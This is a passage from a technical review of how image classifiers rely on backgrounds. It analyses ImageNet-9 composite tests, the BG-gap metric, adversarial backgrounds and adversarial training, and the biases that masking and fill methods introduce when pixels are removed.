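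Size may not fully explain the 23% accuracy. A black box shows the object's dimensions much more clearly than a tiled one, yet the network scored almost the same on both, 23.58% and 22.59%. The outlines in the training pictures weren't cleaned by hand, so many of the "isolated" objects presumably came with a fringe of grass or water, and the network could have learned some backgrounds from these. Animals also tend to resemble their habitats in colour, so a network that learned green insects might classify a leaf as an insect. If either effect contributed, the box itself adds less than 12 points to this network's accuracy.

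The test could also underestimate the leak. Neither network had trained on pictures with a box in them, while the black-box network had 45,405 examples from which to learn, for example, that long flat boxes often hold reptiles, so it may get more information from the rectangle than the other two do. The true leak could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured 12 points, but it would have to be more than three times as large to account for the black-box network's 43 points above chance.

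### Networks trained on all of ImageNet

ImageNet-9 can also test networks already trained on the full 1,000 classes, by converting each predicted class, such as "beagle", to its group, "dog". Xiao and colleagues tested five such networks on the tiled pictures and compared them with five networks trained on the enlarged nine-group set.

| Training data | Unaltered pictures | Tiled pictures |
|---|---|---|
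| ImageNet, five networks | 91.0% to 96.8% | 11.9% to 20.7% |
| Enlarged nine-group set, five networks | 86.7% to 97.6% | 41.5% to 45.7% |

The two sets of networks are about equally good on unaltered pictures, but their scores differ widely when the object is missing. The clearest comparison is between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the nine groups. They score 96.2% and 96.3% on unaltered pictures, but 17.8% and 43.6% on tiled pictures, which lack the object. A network's design seems to matter much less than its training data. AlexNet, when trained on the nine groups, reaches 41.5% on tiled pictures, more than twice the score of any ImageNet-trained network.

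Xiao and colleagues infer that ImageNet-trained networks depend less on backgrounds, but part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. A network trained on the nine groups must choose one of them, while a network trained on ImageNet can also choose any of the 630 labels outside the groups, including "seashore", "coral reef", "cliff" and "stage". "Coral reef" is a sensible answer for an underwater photograph with the fish removed, but it counts as wrong if the scoring accepts only the nine groups.

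Published results strongly suggest that the scoring counts answers outside the nine groups as errors. Ryali and colleagues tested nine self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures and then receive a simple classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet labels. On images with black boxes, six of the nine networks scored between 3.6% and 6.1%, well below the supposed chance level of 11.1%. A network that had to pick one of nine equally common groups could score that low only if the backgrounds systematically misled it. It is much more likely that many of the networks' answers fell outside the groups.

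On that reading, 11.1% is the wrong baseline for the ImageNet-trained networks. Random guessing among the 1,000 labels would give the correct group 4.1% of the time on average (370 relevant labels ÷ 9 groups ÷ 1,000 labels). The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 then scores 4.3 times chance, at 17.8%, and its nine-group counterpart scores 3.9 times chance, at 43.6%. The gap in points above chance is still large, at 13.7 against 32.5, and neither measure is neutral when the networks choose from different lists of labels. Taking each ImageNet network's highest-scoring label among the 370 relevant ones would make the comparison much fairer.

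The same problem affects comparisons among ImageNet-trained networks. Ryali and colleagues tried to reduce background reliance in self-supervised learning, which teaches a network to match two altered views of one picture, by altering the backgrounds too. In their strongest variant, the network also had to reject a different picture that shared the first one's background. With the MoCo-v2 method, this variant lowered accuracy on tiled pictures from 14.8% to 9.3% and raised accuracy on isolated objects from 74.4% to 86.1%. With another method, SwAV, random replacement backgrounds raised accuracy on both isolated objects, from 79.4% to 84.3%, and tiled pictures, from 15.8% to 17.6%. A network that becomes better at giving labels within the right group can gain accuracy on background-only pictures without relying more on backgrounds.

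A scoring effect can't fully explain the puzzle, because the ImageNet-trained networks also have smaller BG-gaps, 6 to 14 points compared with 13 to 22, on pictures where the object is present. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that finer labels force a network to look at the object. A lawn helps to distinguish a dog from a fish but not a beagle from a basset, so a network that must name the breed would have less use for it. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each group, the most that the fish group allows, and trained networks on the same pictures with 144, 72, 36, 18 or 9 labels. The network with 144 labels had a BG-gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 smaller than the network with nine. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a gap of 6.0, so finer labels produced about a quarter of the difference between it and the nine-label network. They also somewhat reduced accuracy on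 unaltered pictures.

The other explanation is the amount of data. They trained networks on subsets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy rose with more pictures, but the BG-gap hardly changed. They describe the cause as an open question and suggest that even more data, perhaps from other classes, might matter.

Both experiments measured the BG-gap rather than accuracy on tiled pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about the difference between 17.8% and 43.6%. Their networks also trained only on the nine groups, which exclude classes such as "seashore", where the scenery is itself the label. Neither experiment could therefore detect an effect of learning the other 630 classes.

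## ImageNet-9: swapped backgrounds and the Backgrounds Challenge

Background-only images show how much label information ImageNet backgrounds contain. To test how a network uses that information when the object is also visible, Xiao and colleagues made three sets of composites from the ImageNet-9 images. They cut out each object along its GrabCut outline and pasted it onto the background of another image, whose original object had been covered with tiles of background.

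In the first set, Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another picture of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a picture of a random class. In Mixed-Next, it always comes from the next class on the list, and the last class takes its backgrounds from the first, according to a blog post by Xiao and colleagues. If the classes are numbered in the order they list them, every dog appears on a bird background and every fish on a dog background.

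Mixed-Rand draws each background from a random class, which should be the object's own class in about one image in nine. Excluding those cases would have made the background a clue, because a bird background would rule out "bird" as the answer. Including them makes the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand slightly smaller. It would be about an eighth larger if backgrounds came only from the eight wrong classes.

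Each background in Mixed-Next comes from the class after the image's label, so backgrounds predict the label, but by a rule that holds only in that dataset. A ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Next scored 78.07% on it but only 8.22%, below chance, on tiled backgrounds without objects. It had evidently learned to predict the class before the background's class.

### The BG-gap and the cost of pasting

The BG-gap measures background reliance as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Pictures in both sets have defects from cutting and pasting. Xiao and colleagues mention rough edges on the cut-out objects and small traces of the old background around them. Mixed-Same is the baseline because its pictures have these defects but their backgrounds still fit the class. If unaltered pictures were the baseline, any accuracy lost to the defects would be counted as background reliance.

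The gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points for one trained on the enlarged nine-group set. The table also includes three other networks from the same study and the drop in accuracy from pasting (accuracy on unaltered pictures minus accuracy on Mixed-Same).

| Network and training data | Unaltered | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Cost of pasting | BG-gap |
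|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3, ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0, ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| AlexNet, nine groups | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, nine groups | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |

Pasting lowers the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points, more than twice its BG-gap. Without the control, an experimenter would have attributed the full 19.9-point loss to the background.

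The two copies of ResNet-50 lose almost the same amount of accuracy in total, 19.9 points after ImageNet training and 20.7 after nine-group training. They differ only in how much of that loss comes from pasting and how much from the background. The conclusion that ImageNet-trained networks rely less on backgrounds therefore depends on Mixed-Same being a good control for both networks, which there are reasons to doubt.

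Two effects make the BG-gap too small. First, a background from the same group need not suit the object. The bird group has 52 classes, so a duck can end up in a forest, and some of the 14 points may be background reliance that the BG-gap leaves out. The second effect applies only to ImageNet-trained networks, which can give answers outside the nine groups, such as "seashore". Backgrounds can cause these errors in Mixed-Same as easily as in Mixed-Rand, so they largely cancel out of the BG-gap.

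Rough cutting probably has the opposite effect. A network that uses the background only when the object is unclear, like the third classifier in the cow-and-camel example, will use it more often once GrabCut has removed an ear or a wing. Its BG-gap on composites could then overestimate how much it relies on the background in intact photographs.

A stricter control is to paste the object back where it came from. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with 800 objects from MSCOCO, using the outlines supplied with the dataset. Li excluded a classifier if pasting changed its number of correct answers by more than eight. Of 20 classifiers, 18 passed on one set of photographs and 14 on another. Pasting can therefore leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged, which suggests that most of the 14 points in ImageNet-9 come from the GrabCut outlines,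 the tiling and unsuitable backgrounds. But the check compares only totals, so it could miss new errors offset by new successes.

Accuracy on objects placed on black gives a rough breakdown of the BG-gap. The nine-group ResNet-50 scores 84.1% on these pictures. A background of the right class raises its accuracy by 5.8 points and a random one lowers it by 8.5, which add up to the 14.3-point gap. If black is neutral, more than half of this network's gap comes from misleading backgrounds and the rest from losing helpful ones. Black may not be neutral, though, since it is itself an unusual background.

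### Pictures that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also sorted the test pictures by comparing a network's answers on three versions of each: unaltered, with a random background, and with the tiled background alone. They describe a picture as requiring its background if the network gets the unaltered version right but the random-background version wrong. About 35% of pictures met this definition for the ResNet-50 trained on the standard ImageNet-9 set.

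The background can also cause errors. In about 3% of images, the network misclassified the original, gave the same wrong answer for the background alone, and classified the object correctly when it was placed on a random background. Xiao and colleagues found that all of these images had confusing backgrounds. In ordinary photographs, then, the background helped this network roughly ten times as often as it hurt, so ordinary training encourages a network to use it.

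The 35% figure overestimates the share of pictures that need a suitable background to be classified correctly. The same network scores 85.95% on unaltered pictures, 73.80% on Mixed-Same and 53.58% on Mixed-Rand. It therefore loses about 12 points even when the new background comes from the right class, and the remaining loss, the BG-gap, is about 20 points. Each picture also got only one random background, and a picture misclassified with that background might have been classified correctly with another. The share also depends on training. The ResNet-50 trained on the enlarged set loses 20.7 points between unaltered pictures and Mixed-Rand, compared with 32.4 for this network.

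### Searching for the worst background

Tests with random backgrounds measure the average case. To study the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for an adversarial background for each cut-out object, meaning one that makes the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. They found one for 87.5% of the objects when the classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on the enlarged nine-group set.

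They also ranked individual backgrounds by how many objects each one caused the network to misclassify. The most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. When the search could choose any of the insect backgrounds for each object, the figure was 66.55%. A small number of backgrounds were far more effective than the rest.

The 87.5% figure means that most objects have at least one background that fools the network, but it doesn't measure how often the network would meet one. Suppose the search can try the test set's 3,600 backgrounds from the eight other classes, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the network. The search would then find a harmful background for 97% of objects, even though a random background would almost never fool the network. Real backgrounds aren't independent, and this network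 fails on 24% of Mixed-Rand pictures, which have random backgrounds. That 24%, rather than the 87.5%, describes its typical behaviour.

The 52% result is better evidence of a systematic weakness. One fixed background overrides more than half of a large and varied set of objects, which is very unlikely to result from luck in the search. But the search targeted only one network, so the same background might do less harm to another.

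Li tested whether backgrounds that lower the accuracy of some classifiers also lower the accuracy of others. The experiment used eight kinds of object, such as cars and cats, and eight kinds of background, such as snow and clouds. There are 40,320 ways to pair each kind of object with a different kind of background. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers in half, found the pairing with the lowest accuracy on one half, and measured the other half's accuracy on that pairing.

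On the photographs used in the search, the hardest pairing lowered the held-out classifiers' accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random pairings. But the hardest of 40,320 candidates will look harder than it is. After allowing for the search, Li could only be confident of a loss of at least 1.3 points, below the 3 points Li had set in advance as the smallest loss worth counting. The result was clearer on 1,600 new photographs, where accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a loss of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. The difficulty does carry over to new photographs, but it is much smaller than the 87.5% might suggest, because Li looked for one rule that would hurt many classifiers on every picture of a kind.

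Most of the loss came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without these, the loss on the hardest pairing was about 3 points, and its lower bound was below Li's threshold. In MSCOCO, 37% of aeroplane photographs include a building but only 2% of truck photographs include the sea, so harmful backgrounds are not always unusual. Li also found that, of 79 pairs of classifiers in which one was reliably ahead on all combinations together, none reliably changed places on the hardest pairing.

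### Training on random backgrounds

If a network learns to use backgrounds because they predict the label, training it on composites whose backgrounds don't predict the label should prevent this. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of their datasets. The table shows top-1 accuracy for four of these networks.

| Network trained on | Unaltered | Object on black | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
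|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 85.95% | 63.23% | 73.80% | 53.58% | 48.77% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.01% | 61.65% | 74.40% | 51.36% | 45.41% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.23% | 74.89% | 71.33% | 71.53% | 71.09% |
| Enlarged unaltered set | 96.32% | 84.12% | 89.90% | 75.60% | 71.21% |

The network trained on random backgrounds scores between 71% and 75% on every set that contains the object, and its BG-gap is practically zero. It beats the network trained on unaltered pictures by 18 points on Mixed-Rand and by 22 on Mixed-Next, but it is less accurate on unaltered pictures, scoring 73.2% against 86.0%.

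Most of the 12.7-point loss comes from training on cut-and-paste pictures and testing on real ones, rather than from losing the information in the backgrounds. In the second row of the table, a network trained on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds match the class, still scored only 75.0% on unaltered pictures. Making the backgrounds random accounts for less than 2 points of the loss.

The last row shows that a network with a larger BG-gap can still be more accurate on swapped backgrounds. The network trained on about four times as many ordinary photographs has a BG-gap of 14.3 points, but it scores 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, compared with 71.5% for the network trained on Mixed-Rand. The two are equally accurate on Mixed-Next. The first network's better object recognition makes up for the accuracy it loses to misleading backgrounds.

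A network can also learn from altered backgrounds without training only on composites, as the self-supervised networks of Ryali and colleagues did.

Waterbirds is a composite dataset designed for training. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes it as birds cut from one collection and pasted onto land or water scenes from another, with the task of telling land birds from water birds. The scene fits the bird in 95% of the training pictures and half of the test pictures. Because the designers chose the strength of this link, Waterbirds is useful for comparing training methods but doesn't show how often backgrounds predict labels in real photographs.

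Researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group, which tends to be one of the mismatched ones. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found that ordinary training gave 96.8% accuracy on average but only 75.8% on the worst group. GroupDRO, which trains to minimize the worst group's error and requires a group label for each training picture, raised worst-group accuracy to 91.0% and lowered average accuracy to 95.0%.

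### The Backgrounds Challenge

Xiao and colleagues released their test sets with a public competition, the Backgrounds Challenge, in the code repository MadryLab/backgrounds_challenge, where anyone can download them to test a classifier. The published scores are far too low to be averages over random backgrounds. Wizwand's *Image Classification on Background Challenge (BGC)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, gives 25.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, although the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the original study scored 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The low score fits a worst-case rule, under which an object counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly on every background in the test. It is also broadly in line with the adversarial search, in which 12.5% of objects were classified correctly on every background.

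The other entries on Wizwand's list, all from January 2021, also use ResNet-50.

| Training method | Challenge score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.9% |
| ReLabel | 34.6% |
| ReLabel with CutMix | 34.1% |
| ReLabel with CutMix and extra data | 36% |

ReLabel relabels training pictures so that each crop is labelled for what it contains. Networks normally train on random crops, and a crop that misses the object still carries the object's label, which trains the network to recognise the background. Correcting these labels probably explains much of the 8.7-point gain, though better object recognition would raise the score too. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels, made no clear difference.

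The name "Backgrounds Challenge" is now also used for the ordinary composite sets. Researchers who say they used it often report plain accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, where a good classifier scores between 75% and 90%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 25.9%, so it matters which test a score comes from.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a network resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image's pixels. During training, an algorithm alters each image to mislead the network as much as possible within a fixed limit, and the network learns from the altered version. Moayeri and colleagues found that networks trained this way often rely more on the background than ordinarily trained networks do, though one might expect them to pay more attention to the object.

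They tested 20 adversarially trained networks, which differed in design (ResNet-18 or ResNet-50), in the size of the attacker's budget and in how that budget was measured. An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the change to the picture, while an ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change to any one pixel value. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger BG-gap than ordinary networks. For the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget in the comparison, the gap was 18.9% of its accuracy on Mixed-Same, against 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, all the ℓ2 networks and 60% of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the background did not match the bird.

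Their explanation comes from a simple linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. They prove that its expected loss under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the ordinary squared error, ε is the attacker's budget, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights, c₁ is √(2/π) and c₂ is 1 − c₁². With no attacker, ε is zero and the formula reduces to σ². With an attacker, the model does better if it keeps its weights small as well as its error.

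Suppose a background feature always equals an object feature. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the object makes the same predictions as one that puts a weight of ½ on each. An ℓ2 attack is weaker when the square root of the sum of the squared weights is smaller. This is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second, so using the background makes the model harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide its budget between two features. For an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the absolute weights matters instead, and it is 1 for both models, so using the background doesn't help. But if the background feature's values are twice as large, a weight of ½ on the background alone is enough, and the sum falls to ½. This matches the theory's prediction that ℓ∞ training increases background reliance only when background features are stronger than object features.

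The evidence from ImageNet-9 is weakened by the fact that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. In the original study, less accurate ImageNet-trained networks tended to have larger BG-gaps, up to 13.6 points for MobileNet-v3, so an ordinary network with equally low accuracy would have been a fairer comparison. Moayeri and colleagues address this with other data. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their ImageNet scores would predict on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual settings and positions. They did not lose more than predicted on pictures with added noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact. Xiao and colleagues had found that adversarial training did not reduce the BG-gap.

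### Composites as matched pairs

A Mixed-Same image and a Mixed-Rand image can show the same object on different backgrounds. Two 2026 studies use such pairs to examine a classifier's response instead of counting its errors.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) started both pictures in each pair from the same uninformative image and revealed them gradually, recording at each step how much the classifier's scores for the two differed. The classifier sometimes reacted strongly to the background while the pictures were only partly visible, even though its final scores for them were nearly the same. The paper calls this fragility and separates it from reactions that point in the same direction as the final difference. In an audit of 72 models on ImageNet-9, changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total reaction by nearly 80% but barely changed the part that agreed with the final difference. A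 measure of background reliance based on partly hidden pictures can therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter hides them.

To find how long a classifier keeps using a background after it is removed, Wang and Lu ran a picture and a copy with a changed background through the same network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the background's location with those from the copy, then checked whether the answer changed to match the copy's. It did in early layers but not in later ones, because information from the background had already spread to other parts of the network. On Waterbirds, the typical turning point came 61% of the way through a ResNet-50 and 57% of the way through a vision transformer. They report further tests on ImageNet-9 in their supplement.

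Their study also tested altering pictures as a remedy. Removing the background raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy on pictures with a fitting background from 98.1% to 93.0%. Correcting the model's internal values at a layer chosen for each picture gave 93.8% on the worst group and 97.2% on pictures with a fitting background. Part of the harm from removing a background therefore seems to come from the altered picture itself, as the drop in accuracy from pasting in ImageNet-9 also suggests.

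### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the composites to compare new models. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained three vision transformers of the same size on about 92 million captioned pictures. Two, InfoNCE and SigLIP, learned to tell matching captions from wrong ones. The third, LeVLJEPA, learned to predict features of the caption from the picture and features of the picture from the caption. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top, using unaltered ImageNet-9 pictures. The table compares their results with those of the nine-group ResNet-50 from 2020.

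| Network | Unaltered | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 96.32% | 89.90% | 75.60% | 14.3 |
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to changes of background, because its accuracy falls 17.2 points from unaltered pictures to Mixed-Rand, while the other two fall 18.1 and 18.7. But those drops include the effect of pasting, which Mixed-Same was meant to control for. LeVLJEPA and SigLIP have nearly the same BG-gap, so LeVLJEPA's advantage over SigLIP comes from coping better with pasting. All three have somewhat smaller gaps than the older ResNet-50, but replacing a same-class background with one from a random class still lowers their accuracy by 11 or 12 points.

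Li's experiment covers a wider range of classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. Every held-out classifier that passed the pasting check lost accuracy on the hardest pairing, and the weakest generally lost the most. On the new photographs, classifiers trained on ImageNet alone lost 7.2 points on average, while five trained on additional data lost 4.6. This fits the suggestion by Xiao and colleagues that data from outside the nine groups might make classifiers rely less on backgrounds. However, five classifiers are too few to confirm this, and they may differ from the others in more than their training data.

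*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) defines a score called object focus as 1 minus the BG-gap, so that it can be used alongside other quality measures. By this formula, the original ResNet-50 scores 0.94 after ImageNet training and 0.86 after nine-group training. Object focus is only informative alongside accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random would be equally inaccurate on both sets and so score a perfect 1.

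Newer benchmarks keep ImageNet-9's method but use different images. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) pastes objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with traced outlines, onto real scenes, textures, plain white or black, and random noise. The scenes and textures come from separate collections, so they contain no tiled strips. Bersch and colleagues keep inpainted ImageNet backgrounds but rank them by how far their meaning is from the object's, which gives a graded test instead of a comparison of only same-class and random-class backgrounds.

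## How the mask and the fill change the result

On ImageNet-9, black boxes and tiled boxes gave different accuracies for the same backgrounds, and silhouettes gave a much higher one because the hole kept the object's outline. Most other research on removing pixels was done to test attribution maps, which are heat maps that help explain a classifier's answer by marking the pixels that influenced it most. Researchers usually check such a map by deleting the marked pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. A background-only test does the same with the object's pixels, so it has the same problems.

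### Black squares and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) cut each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They compared two networks of similar size, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S). They painted the removed squares black for the ResNet and deleted them from the input for the transformer.

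When half of the squares were removed at random, the ResNet gave a few unrelated answers, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", far too often. The transformer's answers stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes.

The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least important squares first, ranked by an attribution map, so losing important parts of the picture doesn't explain all of its errors. They also measured how closely each new prediction was related to the old one in WordNet, the tree of nouns used to form the ImageNet-9 groups. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new predictions had little to do with the picture, while the transformer's were still related to it. In one example, the ResNet labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. The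 transformer labelled it "flatworm" or "sea slug".

Filling the squares with other colours did not help much, whether the researchers used the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but did not remove it. Blur also leaves information behind, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the class of a picture after blurring all of it.

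These experiments scatter small squares over the picture, whereas removing an object usually leaves one large hole. Jain and colleagues found a smaller bias when they used very large squares. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that a ResNet-50 did worse when black squares covered the picture in random order than when they covered its most important parts first. Averaged over all amounts of removal, from none to all of the picture, accuracy was 18.1% in random order and 34.0% with the most important parts covered first. They explain that scattered squares look like a maze, while the important parts tend to lie next to each other. One black box over an object therefore probably confuses a network less than the crossword results suggest.

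One of Jain and colleagues' tests is closer to real object removal. They removed the people from 21,634 MSCOCO pictures and checked whether networks trained to list all the objects in a picture still listed the same other objects. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's. Some change is reasonable, though, because a person's presence is evidence for objects such as ties and baseball gloves.

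### Dropping patches from a transformer

A vision transformer can leave out part of a picture because its later layers can process any number of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that represents one square of the picture and its position. Jain and colleagues created all the tokens as usual, discarded those from the removed squares, and passed on the rest with their original position codes. This method, called token dropping, needs no fill. A convolutional network can't drop squares this way because its filters slide over a complete grid of pixels.

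Token dropping accounts for only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted the squares black for the transformer too, it still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as with dropped tokens.

Black patches can still mislead a transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained one to find tumours in brain scans. On one scan its answer changed from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often a network gives each answer before and after the removal:

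bias = Σ q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of intact pictures the network assigns to class c, q(c) is the same share for altered pictures, and the sum runs over all classes. If a network labels half of the intact scans and 90% of the altered ones as healthy, the bias is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero.

The formula suits random removal better than object removal. Removing random squares shouldn't make one class more common than another, so a shift in the mix of answers signals a fault, but removing all the fish from a set of photographs can legitimately turn many answers into "coral reef". The formula also misses errors that cancel out, such as when a model labels some healthy scans diseased and an equal number of diseased scans healthy.

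### What the mask reveals

Missingness bias usually lowers accuracy on background-only images, and mask leakage raises it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show how a score mixes information from the pixels with information from the mask. They use mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the label, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling, then

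I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The left side is everything the filled picture reveals about the label, which limits the accuracy of a classifier trained on such pictures. The right side consists of three quantities:

- **Pixel information**, I(C;x′|M), is what the picture adds for someone who already knows the mask. This is what the experimenter wants to measure.
- **Mask information**, I(C;M), is what the mask reveals about the label by itself.
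- **The mitigator**, I(C;M|x′), is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the filled picture.

The equation holds because the picture and the mask together give the same total information whether we start with the mask and add the picture or start with the picture and add the mask.

With a plain black fill, the mask is visible in the picture, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the score. Rong and colleagues give the example of a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. The mask covers the object, so the mask's position determines the label and provides 1 bit of information. A classifier trained on the blacked-out pictures can be right every time without any information from the remaining pixels. If the fill left no trace of the hole, the mitigator would rise to 1 bit and cancel the mask information, and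 the classifier would do no better than chance.

Object boxes usually reveal less than that. Suppose 80% of bottles leave a tall hole, 80% of cars leave a wide one, and the backgrounds are unrelated to the label. The mask then gives 0.28 bits of information about the label, and a classifier trained on images with the boxes blacked out can reach 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

Rong and colleagues demonstrated the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, which marked the pixels an attribution method had chosen but contained no pixel values. With the most revealing method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against about 85% for a network given the full pictures. The attribution method computes each mask from the picture itself and can pick out individual pixels, so a mask can amount to a rough drawing of the object. A bounding box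 is described by only four numbers, so one would expect it to leak much less. On ImageNet-9, networks that had not learned the backgrounds scored at most about 12 points above chance on boxed pictures.

A small network trained to label each pixel as original or filled made almost no mistakes when the fill was a single colour. Noisy linear imputation is a fill designed to be harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regular pattern.

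The table shows how much the fill matters when the same pixels are removed. Rong and colleagues deleted the pixels that one attribution method ranked as most important, then tested the original network and a new network trained on images altered in the same way. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Fill | Original network, 10% removed | Original network, 50% removed | Retrained network, 10% removed | Retrained network, 50% removed |
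|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 44.06% | 14.67% | 74.94% | 74.95% |
| Noisy linear | 67.66% | 45.63% | 69.72% | 67.52% |
| Generative model | 74.53% | 66.55% | 74.78% | 70.72% |

When half of the pixels are removed, the original network's accuracy ranges from 15% to 67% depending on the fill. The gap between the original and the retrained network is 60 percentage points with the average colour, 22 with the noisy linear fill and 4 with the generative model. A less conspicuous fill would therefore probably have narrowed the gap between Zhu and colleagues' ordinary AlexNet and the one they trained on blacked-out pictures.

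In the first row, the retrained network is as accurate with half of the pixels missing as with a tenth missing. This would be expected if it relied heavily on the mask, since removing more pixels does not destroy the mask. The generative fill is the hardest of the three to detect, yet it gives higher accuracy after retraining than the noisy linear fill. So mask leakage does not explain every difference between fills, and some fills may make the remaining pixels easier to use.

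### Lost content, fill colour and hole shape

According to Balasubramanian and Feizi, blacking out an object in a picture removes the object's content, adds a new colour, and adds a region with a particular shape. To estimate the effect of the shape, they took pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, masked the object along its outline, and measured the model's accuracy. They then cut the mask into four quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and measured accuracy again. This broken mask has the same area and colour, but its shape gives little information about the object.

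The broken mask also uncovers part of the object, which alone can raise accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi allow for this by comparing masking methods. Every method uncovers the same content, so if one gains less accuracy than another when the mask is broken, its unbroken mask was probably helping the network more. By this test, black and grey fills leak more than layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's own method. Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the object mask and the highest with the broken one. The comparison assumes that a fill colour does equal harm whether the mask is whole or broken, which may not be true. Layer masking might do better on broken masks partly because its holes disturb the network less, whatever their shape.

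Sunglasses are often black, so filling their outline with black leaves something that still looks like sunglasses. Accuracy on this class dropped much less with a black or grey fill than with layer masking. The same happened with obelisks, which are often grey. An experimenter using these fills would wrongly conclude that the network recognises sunglasses from the face around them, and overstate its reliance on the background.

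A black fill can also cause the opposite error, leading the experimenter to understate how much the network can learn from the background. The network often mistook the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for a black grouse with this fill, and it mistook the bee-eater, another bird, for a kite or a vulture. Accuracy on these classes fell more than with layer masking.

Whether this error lowers or raises the score also depends on how the experimenter scores the answers. The same black-filled hole could lower the score on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where "black grouse" is wrong, and raise it on the nine groups of ImageNet-9, where "black grouse" counts as "bird", which is correct.

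### Layer masking

Layer masking gives a convolutional network something like the transformer's ability to skip parts of a picture. It needs no retraining. The network carries the mask along with the picture through its layers, and each layer works as follows:

1. It sets all the values in the masked area to zero, so that nothing from the removed object remains.
2. It fills a border just inside the hole. Each empty cell next to the edge takes the average of its visible neighbours, and the process repeats until the border is as wide as the layer's filter. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this neighbour padding.
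3. It applies its filters as usual.
4. It updates the mask. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of the input cells it drew on was visible.

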